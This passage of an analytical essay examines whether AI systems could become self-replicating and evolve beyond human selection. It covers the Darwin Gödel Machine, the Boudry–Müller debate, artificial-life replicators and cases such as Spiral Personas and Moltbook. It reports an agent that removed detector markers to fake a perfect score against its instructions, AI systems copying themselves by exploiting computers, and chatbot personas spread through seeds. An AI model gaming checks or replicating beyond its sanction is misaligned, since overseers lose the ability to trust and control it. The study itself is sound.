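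1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's test results and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on ten programming tasks, then on fifty more if it can do basic editing, and on another 140 if it is among the best.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

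The choice of parent depends on a weight,

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for all eligible agents. If an agent solved half the tasks and has no children, its weight is 0.5. One that solved a fifth of them has a weight of about 0.047, so the program picks it about a tenth as often. But after nine working children the better agent's weight is down to 0.05, and the two are almost level. This gives weak agents a chance to found a line of descent, and it paid off: the ancestry of the best agent includes two drops in performance.

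After eighty rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, the best agent solved only 23 per cent.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see systems like this as moving towards the ecosystem scenario, in which no person selects which agents reproduce. As the agents get better at coding, they also get better at producing the next generation, because they modify themselves by coding. The program tests the changes, so no person has to approve them.

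One side experiment also shows how quickly a breeder can get an unwanted result. The language model sometimes falsely reported using a tool, and Zhang and colleagues bred agents to stop this. They scored the agents partly by checking the logs for special markers. After only two modifications, one agent reached a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on, although its instructions prohibited this.

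Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests, and the tests largely determine which agents reproduce. None of the agents copies itself in the wild. Details of the program also support his view. The program makes eighty children in eighty rounds however good the agents become, so the population grows linearly and no agent can speed up its own multiplication. Each working child also reduces its parent's chance of having another, whereas a bacterium that divides successfully is no less likely to divide again while food is plentiful. The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive, and they run in isolated environments with strict time limits.

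As Zhang and colleagues built it, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeding programme. Müller and colleagues have a better case about where such systems are heading. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor in which agents can also rewrite the mechanism that generates their own improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. In both cases, AI systems take over more of the production of variation. But Boudry and Friederich's test is about what decides the number of copies, which is a separate matter from making better variants.

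### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026, PNAS published a letter by Boudry, "Domesticated, not feral", with a reply from Müller and colleagues. The letter condenses Boudry's essay on the magic brooms, and he has since answered the reply in another essay, *What Does AI Want?* Both sides think that uncontrolled evolution among AI systems would be dangerous, but Boudry argues that Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close it is.

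Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about what happens when there are many selectors. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. Müller and colleagues think that hobbyists, companies and criminals who all select for different things resemble an ecology more than a group of farmers. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for virality or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Countless people produced the medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without a central plan, and their differing tastes took the breeds in many directions. If a criminal selects a model for its skill at attacking computers, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, much as the harm from an addictive cigarette comes from the tobacco company's pursuit of profit.

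This argument works for traits that somebody wants, but less well for a trait that builds up without anyone wanting it, like the instruction in the working notes to keep the file in every new project. A version that gets copied more will become more common, however much programmers' tastes differ. The result may well be harmless, since usefulness is one reason a file gets copied. But even if people make every copy, the files are still being selected by a criterion nobody chose.

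Another disagreement is over whether more capable systems are harder to control. Boudry points out that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs are now far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. So skill doesn't automatically bring a desire for power. But the example is weaker evidence about agents that can use computers and write code, because a chess program can only choose moves.

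Müller and colleagues stress deception because they think it gives an AI system leverage over people, whether it evolved or emerged from training. Boudry answers that language models only appear to deceive. The survival of a moth's genes depends on whether its misleading wing markings work, but a deployed language model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. The agent that removed the markers complicates his argument, because in a breeding programme a higher score normally means more offspring, however the agent obtained it. This agent may have left none, since the program's rules exclude agents with perfect scores from becoming parents. Boudry can fairly answer that it was not a deployed model, and that the researchers caught it.

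Müller and colleagues object that people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour. He agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but adds that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But breeding sometimes went wrong, and Boudry and Friederich themselves note that some potato varieties turned out poisonous. A bad potato spreads only if someone plants it, so a breeder can correct the mistake by throwing the plants away. That remedy is much less reliable for something that other people and programs are already copying.

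Boudry regards computer viruses as the closest thing we have to feral AI. A new virus may have a temporary advantage, but defenders update their protection long before it infects every computer. This arms race has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He expects docile AI systems to help hunt down feral ones, and adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. In his view, feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if one system improved itself so fast that nobody had time to respond.

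The record of computer viruses is evidence, but mostly about replicators that don't evolve, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Some viruses do alter their own code, but only in ways their programmers specified. Defenders who find a virus also know it is hostile, whereas a useful file that spreads by accident may not look like a threat. Parasites can do terrible harm without wiping out their hosts. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people and never came close to ending humanity. Boudry's comparison with parasites therefore answers Krueger's fears about human survival better than it answers the more modest claim that an accidental replicator could do serious damage.

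To argue that the problem is urgent, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but think the abilities make a shift to uncontrolled evolution possible. They argue that because some experts think society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

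Boudry objects that people applying the precautionary principle tend to count the harm a technology might do and ignore the harm of going without it. He says precaution over nuclear power caused tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots. He is willing to consider a narrower rule for harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

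The dispute over precaution matters less in practice than it seems to, because Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. But such a ban depends on developers knowing what they are releasing, so it would do little about a replicator that its makers mistake for an ordinary file.

The exchange ends with a pandemic comparison that Müller and colleagues had raised when they asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the Covid virus came from a lineage that had undergone hundreds of millions of years of selection in wild animals, while AI has always been domesticated. They answered that he had misread them. They said the routes by which such diseases reach people were already known, and stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts this, because many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to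 be influenza. He thinks it will be just as hard to predict which feral AIs might cause trouble. Krueger made a similar point to Shah about risks that are hard to anticipate, and it counts against waiting until someone can name a specific threat.

Boudry also concedes it is plausible that self-replicating AI systems are bound to get loose at some point, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He expects they would be very hard to stamp out completely once they were reproducing without supervision, since each attempt would favour the versions that escaped it. His scepticism is about how soon this will happen and how bad it would be.

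### Where the two sides part on the facts

Some of the dispute is about words, such as whether breeding counts as natural selection, but evidence could settle the rest. Shah's argument is strong if copying almost never starts unless someone designs it, but much weaker if simple programs begin to copy themselves under ordinary conditions, because then AI developers' lack of interest in replication offers little protection.

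Boudry's claim that AI is fully domesticated could be false even if every company kept perfect control of its models. Text or code that spreads between deployed AI systems would refute it, if the material changes along the way and some versions spread better than others for reasons nobody chose. An agent copying itself in a laboratory test is weaker evidence, because the test shows only that an agent can copy itself, not that anything is already multiplying in ordinary use.

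If a self-replicating process does exist, its prospects depend on whether it can keep finding hosts while people delete it, and on whether its variants improve faster than the methods for catching them. Boudry's comparison with computer viruses depends on defenders noticing in time, and the faster the process copies itself, the less time they have. A thirty-day delay multiplies the number of copies by 64 if it doubles every five days, and by about a billion if it doubles every day and hosts don't run out.

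## Whether self-copying programs arise without being designed

Researchers in artificial life have been testing since around 1990 whether programs can start copying themselves without being designed to. They fill part of a computer's memory with programs, let the programs run, and see whether any begin to multiply. The experiments differ mainly in what the researchers supply at the start, from a complete replicator to random bytes.

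### A hand-written ancestor

The biologist Thomas Ray started with a self-copying program that he had written by hand. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions, in which he placed a single copy of this 80-instruction program. The program finds its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, and subtracts one position from the other to get its length. It then requests a free block of memory of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy, which gets its own turns on the processor. Tierra made one error for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one copy in every 12 to 31 differed from its parent. Once the memory was 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly old ones and ones that made many errors.

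Ray wrote the ancestor to help him debug Tierra, and he gave it no ability except copying itself. Parasites appeared anyway, and one of them needed only a single flipped bit. The ancestor contains a marker that shows where its copying routine starts. With one bit changed, this marker matches the one for the end of the program, so the program measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those. Its offspring lacks the copying routine and can't replicate alone. But Tierra let programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so the offspring uses a neighbour's copying routine. Parasites typically emerged within a few million executed instructions, which took Ray's laptop less than an hour.

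Some of Tierra's host programs then evolved immunity to the parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Other programs took over the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes how Tierra's programs unexpectedly exploited the marker search, which let them use their neighbours' code as well as their own.

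Tierra can't show how copying starts, because Ray wrote the first replicator himself. It does show that a program can lose the ability to copy itself and still spread if something nearby does the copying. A text or data file never had that ability, but it can spread in the same way.

Ray kept the evolution inside a simulated machine because programs evolving in the machine code of real computers could turn into viruses. These would be hard to eradicate, since their code would keep changing. But he also suspected that the danger might never arise, because real machine code is "brittle". Almost any random change breaks a program, and virtually no possible programs work.

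### Random instructions

Other researchers did not seed their systems with an ancestor program. The physicist Steen Rasmussen ran Coreworld, a soup of machine instructions, at about the time Ray built Tierra. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) lists his work among the early demonstrations that self-replicating programs can emerge from a random start. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that the computer scientist John Koza found self-replicating programs by random search in the language Lisp. Earlier, in the 1950s, the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli studied populations of simple interacting elements. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) credits him with complex self-replicating structures that nobody had designed.

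Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories studied this question for two decades. His first set-up had 1,000 memory slots, 700 filled with random instructions and 300 empty, according to *Modelling of abiogenesis* (Tyler, 1996), a mailing-list post that passes on a magazine report. His later system, Amoeba, used 32 different instructions, chosen so that a random sequence would need nine essential ones to copy itself. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports that, unexpectedly, some colonies of replicators had members with only seven, because neighbours ran parts of each other's code. If each essential instruction has to be in a particular place, needing two fewer makes a sequence about a thousand (32²) times more likely to arise by chance. An estimate of how likely replicators are to arise can therefore be far too low if it considers each program in isolation.

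Pargellis later added features that seemed likely to make it much rarer for a first replicator to arise by chance. Replicators still emerged, and *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) describes the stages. Some instructions became more common than others, then short sequences spread through the memory, and finally some of these combined into complete replicators. Useful fragments were already common by the last stage, so it required much less luck than assembling a whole replicator from scratch.

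### Counting the replicators in Avida

None of these experiments gives the proportion of possible programs that can copy themselves, but researchers have worked it out for Avida, a system similar to Tierra. Avida's programs are strings of instructions drawn from a set of 26. For years, researchers started Avida with a hand-written replicator of 15 instructions because they assumed chance would never produce one. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) calculated that finding that exact program by chance would take about 50,000 years at a billion attempts a second. But the calculation covers only that program, and many others might also replicate.

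C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all 26^8 (about 209 billion) possible programs of eight instructions. Of these, 914 could replicate, or one in 228 million. None of the roughly eight billion programs with seven instructions could, and earlier searches had found no replicators with five or six.

All 914 replicators contain three particular instructions, which reserve memory for an offspring, copy one instruction into it, and split it off. Avida's designers supplied these instructions, so they only need to fall into the right arrangement by chance. The proportion of programs that replicate therefore depends heavily on the language. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, note that replicators would be very easy to find if a single instruction meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in".

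One might expect longer programs to replicate less often, since more has to go right. But Adami and LaBar found 58 replicators among a billion random programs of 15 instructions, and 106 among a billion of 30. They explain this with the formula

P = D^(−I)

where P is the chance that a random program replicates, D is the number of different instructions, and I is the information needed for replication, measured in instructions. For the 15-instruction programs, I is −log26(58 × 10^−9), or about 5.1. So only about five of the fifteen instructions' worth of information matters for copying, and the rest of the program can vary freely. A long artefact isn't necessarily a less likely replicator than a short one.

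How often programs can replicate depends far more on how they are generated than on their length. Adami and LaBar measured how often each instruction occurred in the 58 replicators, then generated another billion programs with the same frequencies, without copying anything about the order of the instructions. This time 14,495 could replicate, 250 times as many as before.

LaBar and colleagues examined the 170 replicators from the random samples. They had counted a program only if its offspring could also replicate, which excluded many programs that divided once into two programs that couldn't. When the researchers turned off random errors, the replicators of eight instructions copied themselves exactly, but the longer ones still produced altered offspring because of their own instructions. Most of the 170 could evolve, although about 3 per cent barely improved over a thousand generations.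 So at least in Avida, accidental replicators usually produce the variation that makes them harder to eradicate.

In general, nobody can tell by reading an Avida program's code whether it will replicate, so LaBar and colleagues had to run each program to find out.

### A soup of random bytes

Avida has ready-made instructions for reserving memory and splitting off an offspring. *Computational Life*, a 2024 paper by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes experiments in languages that lack such instructions. The main language was BFF, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two pointers along the program, add or subtract one from a byte, copy a single byte from one pointer to the other, and begin or end a loop. The other bytes do nothing. Code and data occupy the same string of bytes, so a program can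 rewrite itself while it runs.

The experiment goes as follows:

1. The researchers create 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes.
2. The computer picks two strings and joins them into one of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the joined string as a program, with a limit on the number of steps in case a loop never ends.
4. It cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup, with whatever changes they have made to themselves or each other.
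5. It repeats this with other pairs.

No rule rewards copying, but if a string happens to copy itself over its partner, there are then two such strings, and each can do the same to its next partner.

To detect a takeover, the researchers compressed the whole soup, because thousands of near-identical strings compress far more than random bytes do. Replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of runs. They also arose when the researchers switched off random mutation, so that the strings could change only through their own execution. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues got similar results with other languages, including the instruction set of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. They saw no spontaneous replicators in SUBLEQ, a very small language, even though replicators can exist in it. A language that can express a replicator therefore won't necessarily produce one in a run of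 practical length.

The compression test detects replicators only after they have taken over the population. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes some of the original researchers, used a test for individual programs. The test pairs a program with random bytes and runs the two together. It then pairs the resulting copy with fresh random bytes and repeats the process for five generations. After several such trials, the program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved in their original positions. This test can find a replicator that appears briefly and dies out.

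Knierim and colleagues used this test to measure how long the first replicator takes to appear. They concluded that interaction is not an unusually powerful way of finding replicators, which weakened part of the 2024 account. The interacting soup went through an average of five million programs before its first replicator, compared with 29 million for random strings with all bytes equally likely. But random strings took only 450,000 when the researchers made half of the bytes instructions, and 94,000 when they also made one helpful value more common.

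Replicators need interaction to spread, though. In another experiment, Knierim and colleagues blocked many of the steps in which copying joined pieces that hadn't been copied together before. Replicators still appeared but could no longer take over the soup. When the researchers cancelled all copying, so that strings could change only by adding or subtracting one, 40 per cent of runs still produced a replicator within 50 million rounds. Chance can therefore produce replicators where they can't multiply, and they might start to spread if someone later connected them to hosts.

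Cicala and colleagues started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, divided among 32 separate grids, and assigned each grid a polynomial to calculate. Correct answers raised a program's chance of interacting with another from 30 per cent to as much as 100 per cent. But the system never copied programs itself, so a program that solved its task but couldn't replicate was eventually overwritten by one that could.

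Replicators consistently emerged over a million rounds. The earliest successful kind copied itself two bytes at a time, which took all 32 of its bytes. As it spread, it displaced programs that solved tasks, so fewer tasks were solved. A more compact kind, which used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced it. Its smaller size left room for code that solved the task, and programs that could both copy themselves and solve the task spread faster. When the researchers removed the block-copy instruction and two related ones, a different replicator evolved that copied one byte at a time in a loop. It took over reliably only when solving tasks brought more interactions.

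The work of Cicala and colleagues also makes Ray's point about brittleness less reassuring. The Z80 was a commercial processor, and nobody designed its instructions for evolution, but random bytes still gave rise to replicators. The rest of the set-up, however, was very favourable to replication. When two programs interacted, their memory was side by side and each could overwrite the other's, a freedom that modern operating systems do not normally give programs.

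### The chance of at least one

These proportions make it possible to estimate how many artefacts it takes to get a replicator by chance. If each of n artefacts has an independent probability p of being one, the probability that none is a replicator is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), so the probability of at least one is about

1 − e^(−pn)

For Avida's eight-instruction programs, the probability p that a random program is a replicator is 914/26^8, or about 4.4 × 10^−9. The chance of at least one replicator is therefore 0.4 per cent among a million random programs, 35 per cent among a hundred million, and 99 per cent among a billion. The table gives the number of programs needed for an even chance, ln 2/p, for different ways of generating them.

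| Programs | Share that replicate | Number for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Avida, 8 instructions, all equally likely | 1 in 228 million | 158 million |
| BFF, all bytes equally likely | 1 in 29 million | 20 million |
| Avida, 15 instructions, all equally likely | 1 in 17 million | 12 million |
| BFF, most favourable byte mix tested | 1 in 94,000 | 65,000 |
| Avida, 15 instructions, mix taken from known replicators | 1 in 69,000 | 48,000 |

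The estimates of how many outputs it takes to have an even chance of getting a self-copying program differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and AI systems could easily produce even the largest number. But p for AI outputs could lie far outside the range behind these estimates, because a model doesn't pick symbols at random.

A language model's outputs resemble its training data, much of which people thought worth keeping and copying. The data include chain letters, installation scripts and vast numbers of software licences, some of which require anyone who copies the software to include the licence text. A model's outputs might therefore be closer to Adami and LaBar's favourable mix than to their uniform one. But most of what models write is very specific, such as an answer to one person's question about a train or a tax form, and nobody has a reason to pass it on. The first effect would raise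 p and the second would lower it, and no measurements show which is larger.

There is also no single p to measure, because p depends on both the artefact and its surroundings. An Avida replicator does nothing in BFF, and a file that spreads among programming agents may be useless to everyone else. The probability can therefore change when the surroundings do, even if the model that makes the artefacts stays the same. LaBar and colleagues could run each of their programs in a sealed simulation, but safely testing a text or tool would require an accurate enough simulation of its real hosts.

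The formula also assumes that outputs are independent, but one model's outputs are often variations on the same few ideas. A billion outputs may therefore amount to far fewer separate attempts, which lowers the chance of at least one replicator. For the same reason, if one output does spread, the model has probably made many similar ones.

Finally, p counts anything that can replicate, including replicators that would soon die out or lose to others. C G and colleagues ran 200 competitions, each starting with all 914 of their replicators in one population. Descendants of three of the 914 came to dominate in about 65 per cent of the runs, and most of the others never won. For an accidental replicator to spread, its R has to be above 1 among the hosts it meets, which is a stricter requirement than being able to replicate.

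### Soups and ordinary networks

In all these experiments, people who wanted to study replication chose conditions that might allow it, even if they didn't design the replicators. The people who run code repositories, agent platforms and websites have other aims, so it matters which of those conditions hold there by accident.

The simulated worlds all seem to let any program run, but they differ in whether programs can overwrite each other and whether anything clears programs away. Tierra protected each program's memory from the others, and its replicators copied themselves into free space. It also had a routine called the reaper that deleted programs, and in Avida a newborn program replaces a random one when there is no room. Greenbaum and Pargellis's Amoeba had no write protection, and BFF has neither write protection nor a separate clean-up routine. So replicators can arise without overwriting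 others, and they can survive a good deal of deletion. The reaper even helped them by making room for new copies, since it didn't single out copies for deletion.

In all of these systems, almost anything in memory gets a chance to run and loses nothing by running. This is only partly true of a shared code repository. Most files there do nothing until someone downloads and uses them, although installation scripts and automated tests often run without anyone reading them first. The web is more restrictive in one respect, because browsers normally prevent a page's code from changing other sites. A page's text spreads only if human or AI readers copy it elsewhere.

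Agent platforms, where AI agents use tools and exchange files or messages, most closely resemble the soups. A language model may act on instructions in anything it reads, including a document meant only as information. Natural language also tolerates changes much better than machine code. If an agent rewords the line "keep this file in every new project" or misspells a word, the next agent will probably still understand it. Using a language model as the host therefore largely removes the protection Ray saw in real computers, where he thought random changes would ruin nearly every program.

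A replicator also needs somewhere to put its copies. On a public repository, outsiders usually can't change a project without permission, but they can often copy it and change the copy. Copying a project this way is more like reserving new memory in Avida than overwriting a neighbour in BFF. Websites let people and agents post comments, reviews and pages of their own. On an agent platform, where copies can go depends largely on permissions. If every agent works in a separate folder that the operator deletes after each job, nothing carries over to the next agent. A shared folder or long-term memory lets a file pass from one job to another.

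Cleaning is common on real networks, and some of it is much better targeted than Tierra's reaper. Security companies look for malicious code, and websites delete spam, including messages posted many times. A helpful file in a thousand separate projects may trigger neither check. Old copies can also survive for years because storage is cheap. Unlike old copies in a soup, which would keep getting processor time, a forgotten file on a server makes no new copies until something reads it.

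Copying on a real network also costs money. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a deliberately designed replicator that rents a commercial server for each new copy and pays in Bitcoin, whereas Tierra's programs used only simulated processor time. Such a program can't reproduce if it can't pay. A file of working notes needs no money of its own to spread, because whoever runs the agent that pastes it pays for each copy.

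## Whether deployed AI systems have already produced things that spread

Chatbots, AI agents and the people who use them have already passed on texts that look like replicators. But similar texts may not be copies of each other. A thousand of them may descend from one original, or a single model may have written each one independently, or one person may have posted them all. It therefore matters who or what made the copies, whether later copies kept earlier changes, and whether anyone wanted the text to spread.

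Epidemiologists have a similar problem with a disease that keeps arriving from abroad. Suppose S travellers bring it in, and each patient infects R others on average, with R below 1. The total number of cases is then

S(1 + R + R² + …) = S/(1 − R)

and the share of patients who caught it locally is R. If ten patients in a hundred caught it locally, R is about 0.1. The same reasoning works for texts: the share of copies that come from an earlier copy, and not from a fresh start or the original source, is an estimate of R as long as R is below 1.

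### The chatbot personas of 2025

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) described chatbot personas whose users posted texts online that evoked similar personas in other people's chats. A persona is the character a language model plays in a conversation. Lopez called these Spiral Personas because they wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awakening.

In a typical case, someone has long conversations with ChatGPT, usually with GPT-4o, and comes to believe that an individual has woken up inside it. The user posts a manifesto the chatbot wrote, then more and more of its writing. Many users and chatbots also write "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out such a persona in a fresh chat, and "spores", longer files describing one persona so that it can continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked, even on the later ChatGPT 5. Users also moved personas to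 other companies' models, often because the chatbot suggested it.

Lopez found the cases by hand, searching hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. In the comments under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez reports recording 115 cases on Reddit and guesses that the total is between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Lopez recorded cases as they turned up rather than sampling accounts, and the list can't include users who never posted. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, then a trickle, then a jump at the start of April. Numbers fell in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, though the company restored it a few days later after users campaigned for it.

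Several readers thought that the users and a flattering model were enough to explain all this. One of them compared the model to a convex mirror, which enlarges the ideas people bring to it and sends them back. On this view, the personas resemble each other because they have a common cause, not because they spread from one user to another.

The numbers are consistent with this explanation. Lopez estimates, for a different purpose, that people opened about 15.8 billion chats with GPT-4o between 1 April and 7 August 2025. If one in 1.6 million of those chats had spontaneously produced such a persona, there would be about 10,000 cases without any copying. The dates also fit. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March and let ChatGPT remember past chats from 10 April, and a change to a model that millions of people use would produce new cases everywhere at once. Anthropic's Claude models also drifted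 towards similar spiritual themes. One commenter pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 had probably finished its training before GPT-4o began talking about spirals, so it must have developed these themes independently.

But some copying certainly took place. Seeds work, and in the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with one. A commenter who went through months of this reported that a short string of symbols recreated the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, although models that reason at length before answering soon dropped it. Another reader wrote a new seed modelled on the published ones and said it worked. So later texts can inherit features from earlier ones and still vary. The updates may also have helped copying by making GPT-4o a better host, in which case the April jump would partly reflect a rise in R.

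R is hard to estimate. Because users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. If the same is true of the personas, fewer than half came from somebody else's text, and R was below 0.5. The transcripts that started with seeds suggest a higher figure, but there are too few to settle it. To measure R, someone would have to ask a representative sample of users whether they had seen such texts before their own chatbot "woke up".

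It is also hard to say whether anybody wanted the spread. OpenAI had no reason to want it, but many users did, and they tested and posted seeds to make it happen. The texts often express a wish to spread, but this is weak evidence that the model has that aim, since a model playing an awakened AI will write what such a character would say. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, argues that the replicator is the pattern of information that passes between models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A friendly and sincere persona could therefore belong to a pattern that spreads by harming its users.

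The follow-up reports no new cases, but it predicts that if selection is at work, distinct strains should appear within about a year, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting on particular platforms. If the personas still all look alike in late 2026, that counts against strong selection. There seems to be no survey yet that would settle the question. A comment on the follow-up offers a simpler explanation for the personas' style. Vaguely spiritual writing is common in training data and keeps some users talking, so a company that trains a model to hold people's attention may get that style without any selection among texts.

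Lopez's post appeared on 11 September 2025, a little over five months after the jump in April. The general idea was older. One commenter says he posted a picture in November 2022 explaining that when people share AI text online, characters that get themselves copied could have an advantage.

### A phrase that came from an error

"Vegetative electron microscopy" looks much more like an accident. The phrase sounds like a laboratory method but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two separate errors. Software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s read across the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase also appeared in two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single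 dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real method.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had picked up the phrase by having them continue passages from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages, as the most likely place where models first learned the phrase.

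By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers. If the two Iranian papers were the only ones in 2019, that is an elevenfold rise in about six years. The rise doesn't show that R was above 1, because a Farsi speaker who uses the same translation software can make the same mistake without having seen the phrase. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent research, suggested that a model might instead have produced the phrase once, and that a network of fraudsters then plagiarised the text from paper to paper (Retraction Watch, 2025), in which case people would have done most of the copying. Nobody has established how many of the 22 papers got the phrase in each of these ways.

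The phrase is also a doubtful case of an active replicator, since its wording probably did little to get it copied. A language model that absorbed this phrase would have absorbed another stray phrase just as readily. The wording may have helped the phrase get past editors, because it sounds technical. Elsevier at first defended it as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and later issued a correction. But the phrase has no significant variants apart from the occasional "microscope" in place of "microscopy", and nothing suggests that one variant spreads better than another.

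A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in November 2022, about five years after the first of the two Iranian papers, and reported it on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles a week, now searches for it. Snoswell and colleagues note that removing the phrase from training data is harder, because a simple filter would also delete articles that explain the error.

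So the models passed the phrase on but didn't invent it. The case is good evidence that a text can pass from the web into a model and back into print without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that an AI system will originate such a text.

### Ayrey's dialogues

AI systems originated the mock religion that came out of Andy Ayrey's experiments. In early 2024 Ayrey, an artist and programmer in New Zealand, set two copies of Claude talking to each other without supervision. Among many other things, they wrote scripture for a joke religion based on a notorious shock image from the early web. Ayrey published the dialogues and used such material to train another model, Truth Terminal, which promoted the religion from its own account on X. In October 2024 someone else created a cryptocurrency token named after the religion. Truth Terminal endorsed the token, and within weeks speculators had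 pushed its total value to hundreds of millions of dollars.

The first dialogues are a fair example of indifferent production, since neither copy of Claude had been told to start anything. After that, people were behind every step. Ayrey chose which material to publish and train on, and traders repeated the joke hoping to make money. The token's price doesn't measure spread, because it reflects what buyers would pay and can rise tenfold without anyone making a new copy of the text. Ayrey was also watching from the beginning, so the joke never spread unnoticed.

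This case may be linked to the Spiral Personas. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* thought the personas probably descend from earlier material, including Ayrey's dialogues and Truth Terminal, and that if someone removed all the talk of spirals, the other elements would recombine in another form. If that's right, features of the 2024 texts survived for a year, perhaps through training data. But the commenter noted a resemblance without tracing how the material was passed on, and Claude drifted towards the same themes independently, so the resemblance could have arisen without descent.

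### Posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People register agents, most of which run on a program called OpenClaw, and the agents read and answer each other's posts. Within days, some of them had apparently founded a religion about lobsters, called Crustafarianism, and written manifestos against humanity. In principle, the forum is a good place to find accidental replicators, because text passes from model to model with no person in between.

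In practice, a person was often involved. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 people controlled the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists who found that anyone could post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that agents follow configuration files written by people, so an operator can get an agent to spread spam through ordinary posts by telling it to.

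Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their operators'. An OpenClaw agent left to itself wakes at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person may prompt it at any moment. Li calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours has the same average but scores about 1.06. Li counted scores under 0.5 as autonomous and scores over 1 as signs of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent met the autonomous threshold and 54.8 per cent the human one.

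These figures are uncertain because an agent may also post irregularly when its server fails or when it finds nothing to answer. Li mainly checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, which fits the idea that attentive owners brought their agents back first. But Li attributes a later rise in autonomous posting to such agents needing no manual reconfiguration, which conflicts with that explanation. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates from posting patterns and profile disclosures that only 15 to 20 per cent of active posters had some human steering.

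Li's search for the origins of six famous themes is more useful here than the overall percentages. None of the six started with a clearly autonomous agent. Crustafarianism, talk of consciousness and cryptocurrency promotion all began with agents that posted irregularly. The phrase "my human" appeared in 17.2 per cent of posts before the shutdown, but it was in the instruction file that Moltbook gave the agents, so they didn't need to pick it up from each other. After the shutdown, the phrase's share fell to 4.4 per cent, and Crustafarianism fell from 0.51 to 0.18 per cent. Li takes these declines as signs that the themes depended on people, though any fad might fade at that rate.

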